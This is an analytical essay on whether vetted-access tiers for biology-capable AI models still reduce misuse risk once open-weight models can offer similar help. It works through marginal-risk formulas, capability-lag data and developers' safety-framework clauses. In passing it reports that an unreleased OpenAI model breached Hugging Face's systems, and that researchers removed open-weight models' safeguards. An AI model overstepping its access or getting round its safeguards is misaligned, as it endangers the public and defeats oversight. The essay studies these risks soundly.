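# Do trusted-access tiers for biology still reduce risk when open-weight models offer similar help?

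## What an access tier withholds, and why open-weight models put it in question

Under a trusted-access tier, an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. In the life sciences, these users are mostly drug companies, university laboratories and government bodies, and they get detailed help with biological work that could also help someone who intends harm. A safeguard here is anything that limits harmful use, whether a refusal trained into the model or the filters and monitoring that the developer runs around it.

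A trusted-access tier withholds a model's help with biology from people who would fail the vetting or who never apply. But other developers have published capable models that anyone can download. If someone outside the tier can download a model nearly as helpful, the vetting may reduce risk very little.

### AI help in biology

Two kinds of AI model assist biologists. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take questions in ordinary language and can summarise research, plan experiments, interpret data or suggest why a laboratory procedure failed. Biological design models are specialised for predicting or generating biological sequences and structures, such as genomes and proteins. A well-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape a protein folds into.

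The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design models. Language models worry biosecurity researchers mainly because they could help people who lack the training to find or use dangerous knowledge on their own. Design models could help create new pathogens, and a language model can operate design tools for a user. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems.

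Most of this help is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives the standard example: methods for making vaccines can also produce pathogenic viruses. Someone developing a vaccine may have to grow a virus, measure how much of it there is and alter it, and a person planning an attack could want all of those skills. Because the techniques overlap, a developer has to tell the two people apart by their purpose, and a typed question is poor evidence of purpose. An access tier gets round this by having the developer check who is asking and rely less on guessing from the words.

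### How OpenAI's tiers work

One of OpenAI's trusted-access programmes, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. After reviewing an institution's biosafety, security and intended use, OpenAI may let its models give that institution more detailed answers in dual-use areas, while still blocking output associated with weaponisation. The programme exists because, as OpenAI concedes, its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

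GPT-Rosalind goes further, because it is a separate family of models. OpenAI announced it on 16 April 2026, in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). At first only business customers in the United States could apply. An applicant had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance, and keep the model inside a secure environment. More specifically, OpenAI's form for the preview period, *Request access*, required an organisation to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person accountable for safety. The organisation could open the model only to individuals with a defined need. Whoever submitted the form then went through an identity check with a government document.

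Much of the vetting therefore happens at the institutional level. OpenAI checks that a company or laboratory is real and well run, and the institution has to supervise its own people.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the version released in June, says that the model was trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and describes trusted access as "the primary safeguard". OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer on its widely available flagship models while the answer is being produced. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponisation. OpenAI watches for misuse with automated classifiers, account signals and, in some cases, specialist review, and it can narrow or revoke a customer's access. But without real-time blocking, this monitoring mostly catches misuse after the model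 has answered.

Approved users also get a more capable model, though the difference is modest by OpenAI's own figures. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the June version of GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI built it from. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% against GPT-5.5's 55.8% on a test of help with real laboratory protocols, 27.5% against 25.1% on medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long genomics analyses. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every evaluation OpenAI uses to judge weapons risk except virology troubleshooting, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it for. OpenAI put both models in its "High" risk category, below "Critical".

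In June, outsiders probably lacked mainly a model of roughly the public standard that would answer questions the public one declines, rather than a more capable model. To undermine the tier, a downloadable model would therefore need only to come close to an ordinary frontier model and answer those questions. The gap in ability may have widened since then, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers a newer generation.

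The programme has also grown. OpenAI took GPT-Rosalind out of preview on 11 September 2026 and offered it to eligible organisations worldwide. In October it added sponsored places for academic laboratories (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). By November it had split access into two levels (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). "Discovery" covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. "Research" covers frontier biology and includes the newest model. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to move up to Research. At either level, it may use the models only for internal work by authorised staff.

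A tier below both covers OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers in this tier to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and lets OpenAI suspend them at its discretion.

Each expansion of a tier gives more legitimate scientists access to the withheld help, but it also adds people and accounts through which the help could reach someone who shouldn't have it. A tier's leakage is the share of would-be misusers who obtain the withheld help despite the tier. A tier with high leakage removes little risk, even if no open-weight model offers comparable help.

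### Which requests a tier concerns

Proposed access tiers would restrict only part of biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a classification that shows where a tier applies. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for checking whether language models correctly refuse or answer requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three bands, each with a recommended policy.

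| Band | Prompts | What it covers | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A very narrow set of the highest-risk topics, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Detailed methods with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Refuse | Answer |
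| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions that touch on risky subjects | Answer | Answer |

An access tier controls who gets material in the middle band. Everyone may have Related Biology, and even verified researchers do not get material in the top band, Catastrophe Avoidance. Marshall and colleagues allow one exception, for biosecurity specialists who pass extra vetting and need to test what a model can still do with its safeguards in place. They would also keep top-band material out of training data, a stronger measure than refusal because the model may then lack the knowledge altogether.

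The number of prompts in each band doesn't reflect how much of biology the band covers. SecureBio wrote more prompts for the top band than for either of the others, but Marshall and colleagues consider that band a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge. The bands also have blurry edges, and their diagram shows the threshold between acceptable and dangerous knowledge as a gradient. They also tag prompts that involve Select Agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely, so that a developer could open the middle band to researchers in general and still withhold answers about particular organisms.

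OpenAI's policy is broadly similar in that it allows approved users more detail in dual-use areas but still bars weaponisation. However, SecureBio sorts requests by topic, whereas OpenAI's wording focuses largely on malice and on what an answer would enable. The two approaches could therefore treat a top-band question differently when it comes from an innocent research setting.

### What open weights change

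People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog essay on biosecurity, gives Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as examples of open-weight models.

OpenAI's programme depends on people using its models through the company's own service. The company can check applicants because they must come to it for access, and it can monitor use because every question passes through its machines. This control also lets a developer block users. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Someone who downloads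 a model can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't see the questions and has no account to close.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but those refusals depend on the model's parameters, which the user can now change. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, warned that direct access to a model's weights lets people strip out its safety features. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and found that they could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Even unmodified, many open-weight models refuse rather little. The most cautious one that Marshall and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of the prompts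 in BioTIER's upper two bands.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, stresses that nobody can contain these models once they are out. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to 74%, apparently because of a new or stricter filter around the model. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but everyone who has the old one can keep it.

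A company that runs an access tier, such as OpenAI, can vet its own customers strictly but can't control what another developer publishes, perhaps in another country. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall presents the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign of how limited developer-controlled safeguards are.

### Two first answers

How much risk does withholding access still remove when anyone can download a model that is nearly as capable? This is a question about marginal risk, the risk added beyond what the same person could do with the best alternatives already available. For an access tier, the comparison is with the best open alternative, meaning the most useful unrestricted tool, AI or not, that an unvetted person could use instead of the restricted model.

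One view is that an access tier becomes pointless once a substitute exists. On this view, withholding what people can get from a model on their own computer protects nobody, and it burdens honest researchers who are too small, too new or in the wrong country to pass the vetting. SecureBio, which favours safeguards, comes close to this view. It estimates the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability, at around four months. It concludes that even the most robust safeguards on closed models provide "little practical security" if anyone can download a very capable alternative that will answer.

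The other answer is that the tier still reduces risk. A model may do well on tests and yet be less useful to a beginner in a real laboratory. The restricted model may therefore provide more uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when given a tool, than the open one. Even a short lag between the two gives defenders an adaptation window, a period in which to prepare before a capability becomes freely available. OpenAI argues along these lines in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, saying that frontier AI should give an advantage to those who work to prevent and respond to biological threats. Someone who tries to misuse the closed model, out of convenience or ignorance of the alternatives, may also be caught.

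SecureBio's sentence is conditional, so both sides can accept it and still disagree about whether the condition holds. A defender of tiers can doubt that today's open-weight models are capable enough in the tasks that matter to count as alternatives, or can grant that they soon will be and hold that four months is worth having.

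## Setting up the comparison: what could the person do anyway?

People who disagree about access tiers often compare them with different worlds, either one in which nobody has AI help with biology or one in which anyone can download a similar model. A marginal risk analysis requires people to choose the comparison before they argue about the answer. The method entered AI policy through a slightly different dispute about whether developers should publish model weights at all.

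### Where the method came from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much extra risk society bears because of open-weight models, relative to closed models or to older technology such as web search. They adapted a practice from computer security called threat modelling, in which analysts spell out who might attack, how, and with what resources. Their framework has six steps:

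1. Name the threat, including the likely actors and what they have to work with.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used biology as one of their examples. Other researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics. The group led by Kapoor replied that the same information was on the public internet and cited two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. They also suspected that information might not be the main barrier to an attack.

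Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the analyses incomplete. The biosecurity analysis identified a threat but didn't establish the existing risk or show what open models added to it. They cautioned that an incomplete analysis fails to demonstrate extra risk but doesn't rule it out. Using the same method, they found low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, but considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

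The US government took up the idea in July 2024, in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed models, greater with the models in question than with other technology, and greater with future releases than with existing ones alone. NTIA included the last condition because restrictions work best on models that haven't been released yet.

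NTIA also stated that no model available at the time, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks beyond what the internet provided. That finding is now dated. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews newer evidence of uplift, mostly in work done on a computer and much less clearly in the laboratory. NTIA's concern about timing has held up better. Researchers mostly study already-released models, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive too late for the restriction to help.

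*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on marginal risk but measure it from different baselines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm the model will eventually cause.

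### The calculation for an access tier

Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA wanted to know what an open release adds to a world that already has closed models. For an access tier the question runs the other way: what does withholding a closed model take away, in a world that already has open ones? The reasoning is the same with the baseline swapped, and it fits in one line:

**Protection per year = the sum, over types of actor, of: attempts per year × (1 − leakage) × (chance of success with the restricted model − chance of success with the best open alternative)**

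The formula comes from comparing expected successes with and without the tier. Suppose people of some type make *A* serious attempts a year. If the developer gave everyone the restricted model, each attempt would succeed with probability *R*, so the expected number of successes would be *A × R*. Under a tier, a share *L* of these people get the restricted help anyway. The rest use the best open alternative and succeed with probability *O*. Expected successes are then *A × L × R + A × (1 − L) × O*. Subtracting this from *A × R* leaves *A × (1 − L) × (R − O)*, the expected number of successes the tier prevents each year.

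**Attempts** are serious efforts to cause harm, so an alarming question asked out of curiosity doesn't count. The formula assumes the tier doesn't change the number of attempts. This is a simplification, because a well-guarded service might deter some people and a widely available one might encourage them.

**Leakage** is the share of would-be misusers who gain access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles severe risks, lists "trust-based access" as one of the claims OpenAI can make for a set of safeguards. The claim is that the people who gain access won't use the model to cause severe harm, and leakage measures how far it fails. Leakage includes both approved scientists with bad intentions and outsiders who borrow an approved scientist's account.

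**Chance of success** means the chance of completing the whole undertaking. If the hard part is laboratory work, a model that doubles someone's score on a written test may barely change their chance of finishing. Their chance with an open-weight model can't be lower than with textbooks and the internet but without AI, since those resources remain available.

If the open alternative is as good as the restricted model, the difference in the brackets is zero, and even careful vetting provides no protection. The difference can't be negative, because someone with the restricted model can still download the open one.

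But "as good" is a demanding condition. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things that must be true before a developer can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing the risk of misuse, even if the two models are equally capable. Bad actors must know about the rival model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using both models together must give them no extra benefit. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely.

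All three fit into the formula. If some would-be misusers have never heard of the open model, or can't get it running, their chance of success with the "best open alternative" is lower than the model's test scores suggest. If the two models have different strengths, someone with both may do better than someone with either alone, which raises the chance of success with the restricted model. So a tier can still prevent some harm after an open model matches the restricted one on a benchmark. How much depends on how usable the open model is in practice, which a later section examines.

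### Why the formula adds up types of actor

Chan and colleagues argue that uplift differs so much between actors that analysts should model it explicitly. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of skill still limits them. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. States may gain little in relative terms because they already have strong programmes, though a modest improvement to a strong programme could matter a great deal. Insiders bypass verification and monitoring.

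Averaging across such different people can give the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders, none of whom pass the vetting, make 1.4 attempts a year, and insiders, all of whom already have access, make 0.6. Overall leakage is then 30%. If the restricted model would add half a percentage point to an outsider's chance of success and about 2.2 points to an insider's, the average is about one point per attempt. Putting these averages into the formula suggests that the tier averts 0.014 successes a year. It actually averts 0.007, because it doesn't keep the model from insiders, who gain the most from it.

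Labels such as "novice" or "terrorist group" are too vague for this kind of estimate. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators specify six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Estimates of success with the restricted and open models are comparable only if they assume roughly the same user, with the same budget and number of months. If an evaluator tests the restricted model with trained biologists and the open one with undergraduates, the results will mostly reflect the difference between the users.

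Multiplying averted successes by the harm each would have caused gives the deaths or economic damage averted. If harm differs by type of actor, as it would between a state programme and a lone poisoner, it belongs inside the sum. The restricted model might also make a successful attack worse without making success more likely. OpenAI's framework has separate thresholds for these two effects. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* biological or chemical threats. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous *novel* one. For a model near the Critical threshold, a calculation that counted only successes would miss much of the harm the tier was meant to prevent.

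### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. A single type of actor makes two attempts a year, and leakage is 30%. An attempt succeeds 5% of the time with the restricted model, 4% with the best open-weight model, and 1% with neither.

With the open-weight model available, the tier averts 2 × 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.014 successes a year, or about one every 71 years. If nobody had published the open-weight model, the chance of success without the tier's model would be 1%, and the tier would avert 2 × 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.056 successes a year, or about one every 18 years. The open release therefore cuts the number of successes the tier averts by three quarters.

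It is also worth working out the total risk, which the formula leaves out:

| Situation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| Neither model exists | 0.020 |
| Restricted model behind a tier, no open-weight model | 0.044 |
| Restricted model behind a tier, open-weight model available | 0.086 |
| Restricted model open to everyone | 0.100 |

The marginal risk of each model depends on what the other developer has done. In this example, publishing the open-weight model raises expected successes from 0.044 to 0.086 a year, and opening the restricted model to everyone after that raises them only to 0.100. But if the restricted model had been available to everyone from the start, the open release would have added nothing, because everyone would already have had a better model.

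### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the tier's protection in the worked example, 0.014 successes a year, changes when each input rises by 10%.

| Input | From | To | Protection per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the restricted model | 5% | 5.5% | 0.0210 | +50% |
| Chance of success with the open alternative | 4% | 4.4% | 0.0084 | −40% |
| Attempts per year | 2 | 2.2 | 0.0154 | +10% |
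| Leakage | 30% | 33% | 0.0134 | −4% |

The two chances of success matter most because the tier's benefit depends on the small difference between them. The tier would avert twice as much if the true figure for the open model were 3%, and nothing if it were 5%. No experiment on the real undertaking is possible, and an estimate built up from tests of separate steps could easily be wrong by a percentage point in either direction. That uncertainty alone means the estimate for this example should run from zero to double the central figure.

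The sensitivity increases as open models catch up. If the example had no open-weight model, raising the restricted model's figure from 5% to 5.5% would increase protection by only about 12%. So an assessor could be fairly confident that a tier was useful when open models were far behind, but it is harder to judge how useful one is now that they are close.

Leakage has a modest effect at the level in the example. Perfect vetting would raise protection from 0.014 to 0.020, a smaller gain than widening the gap between the models by one point would give. Leakage matters more when it is high, because going from 80% to 90% halves the tier's protection.

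The number of attempts is probably the least certain input and could be wrong by a factor of ten. An error there would scale the estimate up or down but never make it zero. It affects whether the tier justifies the burden it puts on legitimate researchers, but not whether an open model has made the tier redundant, because the same factor multiplies the result with and without the open model.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of a developer catching and reporting people who try to misuse the closed service. It describes a single moment, but open models improve month by month, so a later section adds time to the calculation. And it covers only threats that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own framework, and add that it is not a complete guide to release decisions because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

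### If every developer points to the others

Measuring each model's risk against the other available models can miss the risk they create together. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and either model would raise an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 4%. With two attempts a year, the expected number of successes per year is 0.02 if neither developer publishes and 0.08 if one or both do. Once both models are out, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, so by this measure neither is responsible for any of the fourfold increase in risk.

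The baseline can also rise gradually as models are released. Suppose the first published model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and each of the next three adds another point. Each release adds 0.02 expected successes a year, which its developer might reasonably call small. After four releases, the total has risen from 0.02 to 0.10 a year.

Williams and colleagues argue that when companies define marginal risk relative to competitors, the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for the industry, and one defector can set off a "race to the bottom". Risk can also rise slowly through many small increases that nobody notices, which they call the "boiling frog". They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. They also suggest that pointing to competitors might not protect a company in court.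 If a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and any two would have been enough to cause the disease, each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

Open-weight AI has the conditions for a race to the bottom. CFG points out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Even proposals meant to manage the risk can use a moving baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would match the scrutiny of an open release to its distance from the closed frontier, with intensive testing for models beyond the frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This focuses testing on the releases that would change the most. But if closed models advance quickly, an open model that would have needed thorough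 testing one year could qualify for lighter measures the next, even though its abilities would be the same.

### What developers' own rules allow

Several developers have written comparisons with competitors into their safety frameworks, the voluntary documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. Williams and colleagues found such comparisons, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that companies and other organisations had published by October 2025.

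| Developer and version | What the developer compares its model with | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer with a High or Critical model and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
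| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the threat would not occur without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft takes the model's added uplift into account when judging risk |
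| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Amazon's biological threshold concerns uplift beyond these |

Anthropic and OpenAI openly reserve the right to relax safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparisons earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. This could be less visible, because if a rival's release keeps a model below the threshold, the company has no safeguard to relax and nothing to announce.

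Such clauses follow the same reasoning as the formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company as saying that if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

These provisions have mostly grown broader. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. A general clause replaced this in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such provision. Google DeepMind moved partly in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it dropped a line that had made its adoption of some protocols depend on what others did.

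OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released, or developed, such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are. OpenAI presented the clause in April 2025 as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape", and Fortune (2025) reported that it immediately drew criticism.

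These conditions work differently when the rival's model has open weights. Williams and colleagues worry that a company can't properly test a competitor's model or see all its safeguards. This is much less of a problem with an open-weight model, because OpenAI can download and test it. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, which is hard even for a company's own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them.

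The promise to stay "more protective" than the other developer means very little here. Users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, so almost any filter or identity check on a closed service would be more protective. The clause therefore limits OpenAI almost entirely through its condition about overall risk. Meeting that condition requires estimating the gap between the two chances of success, which is the least stable part of the calculation, and OpenAI's framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase. The company's internal safety group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't extend the clause's public announcement requirement to that judgement.

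Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified a new model under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document about legal requirements and doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework.

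The table shows the other developers' rules as of October 2025. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents undisclosed changes that companies have made to their safety frameworks, so anyone relying on a clause should check the current text, not the announcement that came with it.

### One baseline for the tier, another for the total

The creeping baseline is a serious objection to letting marginal risk decide everything, but it doesn't justify ignoring open models. In the worked example, leaving out the open-weight model would credit the tier with averting 0.056 successes a year when it averts 0.014. A government that believed the larger number might place heavy burdens on legitimate researchers for protection it wasn't getting, or delay measures that would also work against people using open models.

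The objection does show that somebody has to limit the total separately. Suppose a government decided to tolerate no more than 0.05 expected successes a year, again an invented figure. Without the open-weight model, the tier in the example keeps the total at 0.044, which is within the limit. With the open-weight model, the total is 0.086, and even a tier with no leakage would only reduce it to 0.08. Better vetting alone could not meet the limit, so the government would need other measures.

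Checks can also come later, between a design and a physical organism. Chan and colleagues identify DNA synthesis, the step that turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, as a critical point of control. If checks at that stage or elsewhere stopped half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed, whichever model people had used, expected successes would fall from 0.086 to 0.043. The tier's own contribution would also halve, from 0.014 to 0.007, because there would be fewer successes left for it to prevent.

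Measuring how far the overall danger has risen requires a fixed baseline. OpenAI already uses one for part of its framework. Its "High" biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a model that gives novices dangerous help still counts as High even if competitors later release models that give the same help. Judging how much risk a particular access tier averts requires a comparison with the best open alternative currently available.

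NTIA drew much the same distinction in 2024. It supported marginal analysis to avoid treating open models more strictly than comparable systems, but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. A single developer can apply that warning to its own releases, but it can't cap total risk, because most of that depends on what other companies publish. Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible while no regulator or other body monitors overall risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the developers' frameworks as voluntary, with differing thresholds and commitments.

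## How far open-weight language models trail in biology

Nobody can directly measure the two chances of success in the protection formula, so evaluators compare models' test scores. They usually report the difference as a capability lag in months. Most published lags come from general tests that contain little biology.

### Calculating a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high to the open model's release. The web analysis *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by yaroslavvb, measures lag this way on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

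The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the scores and dates needed to do the sum by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. These are some of its scores from May 2026:

| Model | Type | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 13 November 2025 | 149.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
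| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored just below Kimi K2.6, and Gemini 3 Pro scored above it. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so it lagged by about five months.

The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it trailed the best closed model in the table, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, although Kimi K2.6 had still taken five months to reach Gemini 3 Pro's level. The two measures also differ for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. By yaroslavvb's count, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed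 model, Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60.

The gap in points helps estimate how much more the restricted model can do today than open-weight models, which is the quantity used in the protection formula. The lag in months indicates how long defenders have before today's restricted abilities become freely available. If closed models improve quickly, the gap can be large even when the lag is short.

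The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, and it grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. If nothing better than Kimi K2.6 had appeared by 28 May, the same subtraction would have given 191 days, or more than six months. Lags quoted for a single new model therefore tend to be shorter than averages over a period.

### Estimates from general tests

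Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI treated an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model was "not significantly better," which is a lenient test. To account for uncertainty in its index scores, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model passed if it beat the closed model in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four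 months to six.

One reason to allow some leeway is that the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model would trail by at least eight months, because GPT-5 had passed that level the previous August. At the top, it would have been ahead of every closed model in the table that was out at the time. But the stricter rule is the better guide for deciding whether an open model is as good as a restricted one, because it requires that the open model has probably caught up, while the lenient rule requires only that it might have.

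The 8-point gap also looks larger than "four months" suggests. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a different method and got a result close to Epoch AI's stricter figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point and had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

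CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking human exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

**Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI fitted this statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks. On CAISI's chart scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one AI model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, another that scores 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them.

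Other estimates fall in or near the same range. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The November update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) said only that open-weight models were less than a year behind. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on a model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, judged that model at least four months behind, with six months as the writer's median guess. SecureBio specialises in biology, but its four-month estimate, which the case against tiers relies on, compares the general capabilities of closed and open models.

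### What evaluators have measured in biology

Two of the published comparisons of open and closed models include biology tests, and the more informative one is well over a year old.

OpenAI published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* on 5 August 2025, the day it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. To find out how dangerous someone could deliberately make the model, OpenAI's researchers trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing. They called this malicious fine-tuning, and compared the resulting model with other open and closed models.

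Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level for biology. o3 had come out 111 days (3.6 months) earlier, so gpt-oss lagged by more than that on these biological evaluations, though the study doesn't show how much more. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might be marginally more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, and it considered both results when it decided to release the model.

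This study suits the question about access tiers better than most because it specially trained an open model before testing it. Testing the model as published could underestimate what a determined user would get from it. But the result is out of date. The trained model still fell short of o3, which scored 147.27 on Epoch AI's general index, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 had passed that score by April 2026. The finding therefore gives little reassurance about the open models of late 2026.

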